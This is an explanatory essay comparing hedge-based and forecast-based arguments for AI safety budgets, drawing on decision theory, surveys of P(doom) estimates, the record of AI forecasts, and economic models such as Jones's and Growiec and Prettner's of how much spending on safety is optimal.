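# Arguing for AI safety spending as a hedge or on a forecast

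## What does it mean to argue for safety spending as a hedge?

Safety spending is money, staff or computing power used to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to build systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and work such as testing models before release. AI companies, governments and charities all do some of it. People who argue for this spending on a forecast estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and by when, and derive the budget from that estimate. Those who argue for it as a hedge admit that nobody can make that estimate with confidence, but say a moderate sum makes sense anyway, much as a household insures its house without forecasting a fire.

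### One request, written twice

Take an AI company whose research director wants $50 million for a safety programme. The company and its figures are imaginary. The director's first draft to the board reads:

> There is a 10% chance that one of the company's systems will cause a disaster by the end of 2030, costing the company $20 billion. The proposed research would remove a tenth of that risk. The board should approve $50 million for it.

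The second draft asks for the same sum:

> Nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Well-informed staff put the chance at 1% to 20%, and a disaster could cost from $5 billion to $200 billion. The research would remove about a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. The request is capped at $50 million, which is half a per cent of what the company spends on computing.

The first draft is a forecast argument, in which the spending is worthwhile because the board believes a stated estimate of the risk. It relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion. Removing a tenth of that loss is worth $200 million, four times the $50 million price. But a board member who thinks the chance is 1% gets $20 million from the same calculation and reasonably votes no. The break-even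 probability is 2.5%, where the expected benefit is exactly $50 million.

Estimates of this kind also change. In June 2025, the blogger Liam Robins put his "P(doom)", slang for the chance that AI dooms humanity, at 2.76% (Robins 2025, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*). Fourteen months later he put it at 17.42% (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). He now quotes the earlier figure as 3.38%, but the increase is at least fivefold either way. On a forecast argument, he would value the same research programme at least five times as much, even though what the researchers could do had not changed.

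The second draft is a hedge argument. Its claim is that the spending is worthwhile across the plausible range of risks, so the board need not settle on a single estimate. At the mild end of the director's range, a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, the research is worth $5 million and the company has overpaid by $45 million. At the grim end, a 20% chance of losing $200 billion, it is worth $4 billion. A strict hedge argument requires the spending to be worth at least its cost at every point in the range, so these figures fail that test. A looser form requires only that the spending be worth its cost over most of the range and lose little elsewhere. Anyone who relies on the looser form needs to explain to the board why the grim end should outweigh the mild end when nobody will say how likely each one is.

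### Risk and ambiguity

Whether such a reason exists depends on the kind of uncertainty the board faces. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which people can measure with numerical probabilities, from uncertainty that they can't. His second category included decisions with no record of past frequencies, events that are in some sense unique, and important choices that people make once and for all. An AI catastrophe fits all of these descriptions.

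Later theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, made a strong argument in reply that a person's bets reveal a probability, even if the person wouldn't state one. If the bets are consistent enough, the uncertainty that Knight called unmeasurable can be measured.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which this fails. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in a proportion the player does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player who draws the colour she bet on wins $100. She typically does not care which colour she backs within either urn, but she prefers Urn II whether she is betting on red or on black. No probability fits both preferences. The first implies that red in Urn I has a chance below one half, and the second implies the same for black, yet the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg's evidence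 came mostly from informally questioning colleagues, though he also cited a nearly identical experiment with similar results. Many of the people he asked, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the inconsistency.

These players dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty where the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, so it can be high even when information is plentiful, if experts disagree. He named the results of research and development as a likely case. The director's staff give estimates from 1% to 20%, which the second draft presents as ambiguity, while the first draft treats the same situation as a risk.

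Ellsberg also imagined how a cautious person might defend a choice under ambiguity, and the defence is close to a hedge argument. This person prefers actions whose expected value is "relatively insensitive to the particular distribution" of probabilities, as long as those actions don't give up too much expected value under the best-guess distribution. A follower of Savage objects that the best guess already gives the bad cases their proper weight, so dwelling on them counts them twice. The cautious person says of the best guess, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", because it rests on very little evidence.

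This dispute need not change the imaginary board's vote. Suppose one member sides with Savage and insists on assigning weights. If she puts 98% on the mild end of the range and 2% on the grim end, the research is still worth about $85 million on average, and she approves it. The loss at the grim end is so much larger that a little over 1% of the weight there is enough for her to approve. A member who refuses to assign weights can vote the same way, but needs some other rule for choosing. The two members vote differently only when the gap between the mild and grim losses is smaller, or when one of them puts close to zero weight on the grim end.

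### Hedge, insurance and prevention

People who argue for safety spending as a hedge use the words "hedge" and "insurance" almost interchangeably, but in finance they are different transactions. *Hedging Financial Risk* (2005), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, defines insuring as paying a premium, a small certain loss, to reduce or remove the possibility of a larger one. It defines hedging as reducing the risk of loss by giving up the possibility of a gain. Its example is a farmer who expects to harvest 100,000 bushels of wheat in a month and uses a futures contract to fix the price today at $3.00 a bushel. If the market price falls to $2.50, the crop brings in $250,000 and the contract adds $50,000. If it rises to $3.50, the crop brings in $350,000 and the farmer owes $50,000 on the contract. Either way, the farmer ends up with $300,000. With insurance, the farmer would have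 kept the gain from a higher price, minus the premium.

Safety research instead belongs with what economists call self-protection. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines self-protection as an investment that reduces the probability of a loss, and "self-insurance" as one that reduces the severity of a loss. The paper groups both under prevention, but the narrower sense of the word that suits AI safety covers only self-protection.

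To illustrate the differences, suppose someone's only asset is a $1,000,000 warehouse with a 2% chance of burning down this year. The prices here are also made up.

| What the owner buys | Chance of fire | Wealth without a fire | Wealth after a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A fire policy for $25,000 | 2% | $975,000 | $975,000 |
| Sprinklers for $10,000, which halve the damage | 2% | $990,000 | $490,000 |
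| New wiring for $10,000 | 0.5% | $990,000 | –$10,000 |

The new wiring has the best expected value of the three purchases, since it removes $15,000 of expected loss for $10,000. It is also the only one that makes the worst outcome worse, because if the warehouse burns anyway, the owner loses both the building and the money spent on wiring. An owner who wants above all to avoid ruin will buy the insurance policy but may hesitate to buy the wiring. More generally, in economic theory, people who are more averse to risk buy more insurance but do not always spend more on making a loss less likely.

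The $50 million programme is like new wiring, which makes a fire less likely. Some safety spending is more like sprinklers, such as a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving system before the damage spreads. But none of it compensates the company after a disaster, as an insurance policy would, so insurance is only a partial analogy for safety research. Both involve a limited, certain cost now to guard against a large, uncertain loss later, and in both cases a year without a disaster does not prove the money was wasted. However, insurers set premiums using records of past fires, while no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and the board has no market price to help it judge whether $50 million is a fair sum. Most importantly, the fact that cautious people buy insurance does not imply that they will fund safety research.

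Safety spending pays no compensation if the harm still happens, but this matters less for the gravest harms. The economists Cook and Graham pointed out that the standard theory of insurance and self-protection dealt with goods that have a market value and left out irreplaceable ones, for which no market offers a perfect substitute. Money can replace a warehouse but not a life. Prevention is the only protection against harms for which compensation is worthless, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to collect it.

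"Hedge" fits a little better than "insurance" in one respect, because a company that moves researchers and computing power from product work to safety work gives up a possible gain, as the farmer does. Outside finance, "to hedge" can also mean, more loosely, to prepare for a case that one does not expect. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses it this way in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. He recommends that governments hedge against transformative AI arriving early, while the world is least prepared, by giving that possibility somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for such AI and added that one should hedge against the early cases without overcommitting to them.

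### Whether the argument is valid, and whether it persuades

A budget request can fail because it gives a careful listener no good reason to spend, which makes it invalid in the everyday sense, or because it gives a good reason but doesn't persuade the listener. Ellsberg made a similar distinction when he noted that Savage cared whether his axioms were sound rules for choosing, while Ellsberg cared more whether they predicted what thoughtful people choose.

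The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want action, and that 1% is enough. He illustrates this with the $10 million at which the US government generally values a statistical life when it sets safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $86,000. This is a hedge argument because Jones uses 1% as a low threshold that many different beliefs would meet, and his conclusion still holds if the true probability is 5% or 50%. He goes too far when he adds that what matters is that the risk is "there and not zero". The same calculation values avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of death at one cent, so a hedge argument needs a minimum probability even though it doesn't need a best estimate.

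In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues for safety spending as a hedge. He compares global catastrophes, including those caused by AI, to an accident at a nuclear power plant, which is very unlikely at any given reactor but still worth paying safety engineers to prevent. He considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the chance of an existential catastrophe this century and leans towards 1%, but admits that "these are all basically made-up numbers". His argument does not depend on them. He gives rough weights to several ways of estimating the risk, some of which produce alarming answers, and argues that only someone extremely confident that disaster won't happen, perhaps putting the chance below one in a million, could justify spending nothing. He also thinks we should spend nowhere near all of the world's resources on safety.

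The online essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that AI will probably change the world very fast, that such change is hard to steer, and that a terrible result is therefore possible. It estimates no likelihoods and calls talk of a precise P(doom) "distracting at best". This argument may be enough to make somebody pay attention, but a board could not use it to decide whether to approve $50 million or $50,000. The essay recommends competent institutions and a deeper understanding of the technology, without suggesting how much to spend.

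Another weakness of the hedge argument is that it does not show that safety spending would reduce the risk. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026), which reduces the case to a few premises, argues that urgent research and precaution are warranted even if there is only a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. A reader commented that this conclusion would not follow even if he granted the 1%, because large companies and some governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about safety research to judge. The reader may be wrong about the research, but both of the director's drafts assume that the programme removes a tenth of the risk. A wide range of possible dangers does not support that figure, and if the true figure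 is zero, both requests fail. Jones's fuller model of optimal spending allows for the possibility that spending has no effect, and in about a third of its simulations the best level of spending is zero.

A sound argument can still fail to persuade. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects that many ministers who hear that experts find a wide range of dates credible will pick the date that suits them, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. A single date is harder to evade than an honest range, but if the year passes without the predicted event, the people who named it lose credibility, including those who meant it only as one possibility among several.

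A request can also fail in the opposite way, by persuading its audience for bad reasons. A reader of *X-Risk Agnosticism* observed that people tend either to exaggerate probabilities between 0.1% and 5% or to ignore them, which gives campaigners a motive to push their guesses slightly higher. He wrote that some would call this manipulation and others a helpful nudge against a known bias. In the board's case, a director who privately believes 2% but writes 10% may well get the $50 million, even though the calculation comes to $40 million with the director's own estimate.

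## How far can forecasts of AI risk carry the case for spending?

The imaginary director's 10% is close to what many AI researchers believe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024. According to the blogger Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. If the board could rely on figures like these, a forecast would be enough to justify the spending without a hedge argument.

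### What the forecasts say

Grace's team asked 1,321 researchers for the same probability in 2023. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. A board that uses the mean will value the same research about three times as highly as one that uses the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 language models, but the models learned from what people have written on the subject, so their answers add little independent evidence.

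People with a record of good predictions tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction before 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million. In the director's calculation, this change in how the question was asked would cut the value of the research from $40 million to $67.

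Graduates may be easier to sway than specialists, but wording affects specialists too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years between two questions, one about AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical human and the other about the full automation of labour. These events are not quite the same, but few people would have guessed that the dates would differ by so much.

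Several estimates from 2026 are much higher, but they cover different outcomes and periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total, and people who rate dangers one at a time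 can easily overestimate each one.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction promotes the idea of it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Most did not name existential threats, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with Grace's result, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still worry more about something more likely.

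### The case against acting on these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a trusted theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

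An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Nobody can tell from these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The lack of a reference class is a convincing objection to forecasts of extinction but a weaker one to forecasts of smaller disasters, because cyberattacks and software failures have a history. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this lack a matter of degree. The director's $20 billion disaster falls between extinction and these smaller disasters.

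Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how rare the large ones are. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Even plentiful data are not much use without such a theory. For example, titotal extended the trend in a data set of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism would kill everyone within 50 years. A slight bend in the trend line would make that number a thousand times smaller, and he advised readers not to take it seriously.

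Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that track records cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so exaggerates every danger rarer than that, sometimes enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show with 95% confidence that the first is better. Their conclusion is too strong, because if both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question is also about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Forecasters could build up such a record on floods or bank failures, but it would not tell a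 board whom to believe about AI, because skill with floods may not carry over. The conclusion therefore still holds for AI risk, which lacks a set of comparable past events on which to test forecasters.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. One reader may take a "negligible" risk to mean 1% and another one in a million, and a stated probability exposes the difference. They are right about this, but a clear number can still be inaccurate. They also argue that numbers make people accountable. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Anyone can now check who was right. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction that way, but two people who disagree about extinction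 can both forecast nearer events, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use too, since they favour forecasting AI milestones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay threatens the director's case less than its title suggests. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a disputed number, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, but they accept that forecasts may help companies. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", which is close to a hedge argument. The director's programme returns only a tenth of its cost at the mild end of the range, so it would fail the second condition unless it had some other benefit, such as more reliable products. One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if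 the risk is high.

### How AI forecasts have fared

Most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities so far have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Grace's 2024 survey, the source of the 10% figure, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

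Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year's test scores were mostly close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer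 the superforecasters' to the AI experts'.

Someone can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its dangers, or the reverse, because a catastrophe takes more than a capable system. Somebody has to give the system enough access to do damage, the system or its user has to do something very harmful, and safeguards have to fail. Suppose two forecasters both put 90% on sufficiently capable AI by 2035, but one gives each of these three further steps a 50% chance and the other gives each 5%. The first arrives at an 11% chance of catastrophe and the second at about 0.01%, a thousandfold difference despite identical forecasts of capabilities.

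Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can itself mislead. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal points out, Silver probably went wrong by ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because only some of the questions concerned AI. Still, the result gives a board no reason to find the most accurate forecasters and adopt their P(doom).

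### What a forecast gives a budget

Even a doubtful forecast supplies things that a hedge argument leaves out, including an estimate of how much the research is worth. If the board accepts the 10%, it knows that the research is worth up to $200 million, whereas the second draft caps the request at half a per cent of computing costs and gives no reason to prefer that to a tenth of the amount. But the estimate is only as good as the probability behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that race to build advanced AI and compares the race with a common rule for all of them. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but by 21 points if that chance is 25%, so the estimated benefit falls roughly in proportion to the forecast.

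A forecast can also help set a deadline. A ten-year research programme is little use for systems that will arrive in five years, and a director who accepts only that AI may be dangerous some day has no basis for choosing between a ten-year programme and a five-year one. The board needs forecasts of capabilities, which people can check, rather than a probability of doom. A funding request can therefore use the hedge argument to justify spending and a forecast to justify the timing.

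Ranking risks is harder with a hedge, because "AI may be dangerous" is equally true of every danger on the list. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also rated the 24 risks assuming that people take pragmatic measures against them. The number with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These judgements are as subjective as any P(doom), but unlike P(doom) they indicate which dangers would remain after ordinary measures. Anyone setting a budget needs to know what the money would change, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, and a probability of catastrophe alone doesn't include an estimate of that.

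### What a missed date costs

A forecast can also turn out wrong in public, which lets people learn from the error and lets critics cite it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and a superintelligence then destroys humanity. Less than a year later the group released a new model with later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* covered both the delay and the objections of critics such as Gary Marcus, who dismissed the grimmer scenarios as speculative fiction that distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

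The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that several newspapers had exaggerated the change. The newspapers had compared the group's old mode, the single most likely date, with a new median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If a forecaster thinks AI might take a very long time, the median is later than the mode, so this comparison shows a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. The group conceded that it had not displayed the old medians prominently. Its dates did move later, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier, and by October Todd counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events running at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

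Critics can use a failed forecast against warnings about AI risk even when the forecast was about something else. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, once predicted that AI would replace radiologists, which has not happened. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a September article on the conservative site Townhall, used that error to argue against AI "doomerism". Although the error makes an effective headline, a bad forecast about jobs is no better a guide to Hinton's judgement of extinction risk than a good forecast about mathematics tests would be.

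The director's first draft runs the same risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster by the end of 2030 also sees a 90% chance of none, while a sceptic who says 1% sees a 99% chance of none. If 2030 ends without a disaster, that favours the sceptic's estimate by only 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. But a board that remembers "disaster by the end of 2030" may still turn down the next request. The second draft avoids this by naming no date, but that also leaves the board with no point at which it could find out that the director was wrong.

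## How much spending can be justified when the risk is uncertain?

Justifying the director's $50 million cap requires comparing what the spending costs with what it protects. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this for the United States as a whole. He considers even a 1% risk enough to justify action, and asks how much. His main results count only the lives of people alive today, so they don't depend on how anyone values future generations.

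### From the value of a life to a budget

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption and safety, and who faces a single chance of extinction some years from now. This person should keep adding to safety until the next dollar would do just as much good as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, that point comes when

> s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

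The left side is safety spending divided by consumption. On the right, effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and the risk is the remaining chance of extinction. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. At the official value of $10 million, a life is worth roughly 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is about $56,000 a year.

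Jones then picks values that he considers low. He sets the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, which means that even a hundredfold increase in spending would cut the risk by less than 5%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be right to spend nearly 1.8% of national income on reducing the risk. The figure is half as large for someone who thinks the risk is 0.5%, and about five times as large for someone who thinks it is 5%.

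Jones uses Covid-19 to argue that such sums are not absurd. The pandemic killed about 0.3% of Americans, and people's efforts to avoid infection cost the country nearly 4% of a year's GDP. If avoiding a 0.3% risk of death was worth 4% of GDP, he suggests, avoiding an AI risk at least as large could be worth a similar amount. But the 0.3% died despite those efforts, so the 4% should be compared with the deaths that the efforts prevented. At $10 million a life, losing 4% of GDP was worthwhile if it saved about 115,000 Americans, which is plausible but is a separate claim. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount. The pandemic does show that a rich country can give up several per cent of its income when people are dying, but it is weaker evidence that a country would do so for a danger that nobody has seen.

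### What the full model recommends

The 1.8% is a rough calculation, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. Jones's full model accounts for this. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that reducible half, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

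In the cases Jones reports, changing one assumption at a time alters the best budget substantially, but never takes it below 5% of GDP. The best budget is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the risk is 2%. It falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It also falls if spending is either less or more effective than the baseline assumes. If a year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk instead of 50%, the best budget is 7.2%, because each dollar buys less safety. If it removes 80%, the best budget is 12.5%, because less money is needed. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline budget to 29.5%.

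Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the main values at random from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all, and the value of a life varied from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 12.8%. Jones repeated the main results in slides from August 2025 and in his January 2026 interview with Gilson.

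The simulations resemble a hedge argument in that they cover a range of beliefs instead of relying on one. But the 8.1% is an average of the best budgets for different worlds, which are zero in a third of cases and average about 12% of GDP in the rest. A government has to choose one budget before it knows which world it is in, and the average of the best budgets is not generally the best single budget. The ranges are also assumptions. Jones has no data showing that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk, or any other share.

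### The break-even probability

The model can also answer a question that suits a hedge better, which is how small the risk would have to be before spending nothing became the best choice. Spending is worth starting if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's baseline, three numbers decide this:

- The first spending lowers the reducible risk at a rate of −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) = 6.93. The 10 is the number of years of spending, and the 0.5 is the share of the reducible risk that a year's GDP removes.
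- Half of the total risk is reducible, which gives 0.5.
- A life is worth 180 × 30/40 × 0.99¹⁰ = 122 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year.

The break-even probability is 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or 0.24%. If the spending were a tenth as effective, so that a year's GDP would remove only 5% of the reducible risk, the first factor would fall from 6.93 to −10 × ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.513. The break-even probability would then rise about thirteenfold, to 1 ÷ (0.513 × 0.5 × 122), or 3.2%.

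Both thresholds are too low, however, because the formula sets ten years of safety benefits against one year of costs. Jones measures safety spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in units of one year's. In the baseline, the average American gives up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million a life, so anyone who accepts that value should reject the spending. Jones avoids this mistake in his introduction, where he divides the value of removing a 1% risk by the 10 or 20 years over which people would pay for it.

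Counting all ten years of costs makes each threshold ten times higher:

| Share of reducible risk that a year's GDP removes | Break-even risk, Jones's formula | Break-even risk, counting all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 32% |

With this correction, the best budget in Jones's baseline is zero, because the 1% risk is below the 2.4% threshold. By a rough calculation, it is also zero in more than four-fifths of his simulations, up from a third. His large budgets are still right for people who think the risk is much higher. Someone who puts it at 5%, the median in Grace's 2023 survey, should want to spend 8.3% of GDP a year, rising to 15.8% for someone who puts it at 10%.

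This weakens the case for spending as a hedge. With a threshold of 0.24%, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be high enough to justify some spending, although that estimate covers the whole period to 2100. With a threshold of 2.4%, the superforecasters' estimate is too low and the experts' 3% is only just high enough. Readers then have to decide which group to believe, as they would if the argument rested on a forecast. They still don't need an exact forecast, since 3% and 30% are both above the threshold, but nobody can work out the threshold without some evidence of how well the spending works.

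### How much the answer depends on values

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about how bad extinction would be compared with other losses. Growiec and Prettner (2026) show how much this matters in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how large a risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept when deciding whether to build an AI that takes over the economy. If the AI shares human aims, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once.

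The answer depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if risk aversion is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if risk aversion is 2. Above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even explosive growth can make up for only a limited risk of extinction. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most empirical estimates are above 1.

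These results also depend on a choice that gets much less attention in the paper, namely how far above bare survival people already live. The figures fit only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to live, which for an American would put that minimum at around a dollar a year. People are then so close to the ceiling that growth has almost nothing left to offer. If today's consumption is instead 100 times the minimum, or roughly $500 a year for an American, the same equations give a more tolerant planner:

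| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Same, if people consume 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

People could accept a higher extinction risk from AI if it also lowered mortality. Jones describes an earlier model of his in which AI brings 10% growth and a person with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 accepts an extinction risk of at most 2%. If AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, even a person with a risk aversion of 3 accepts a risk of about 25%, because dying of cancer and dying from AI are equally bad for the person who dies. This reasoning covers only people alive today, and someone who also cares whether humanity continues would accept less risk.

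Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development and ask what the planner would pay to make it safe. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But these figures are the most the planner should pay for a perfect cure, and no such cure is available. If research lowered the 10% risk to 9%, the same method would value it at about a fifth of consumption a year. That is still a huge sum, but it depends on research lowering the risk by a full percentage point.

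Critics also question whether $10 million is the right value for a life when the danger threatens everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She estimates that the United States will have spent about $3 billion to reduce, by about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Using her figure would raise every break-even probability given above by another factor of ten.

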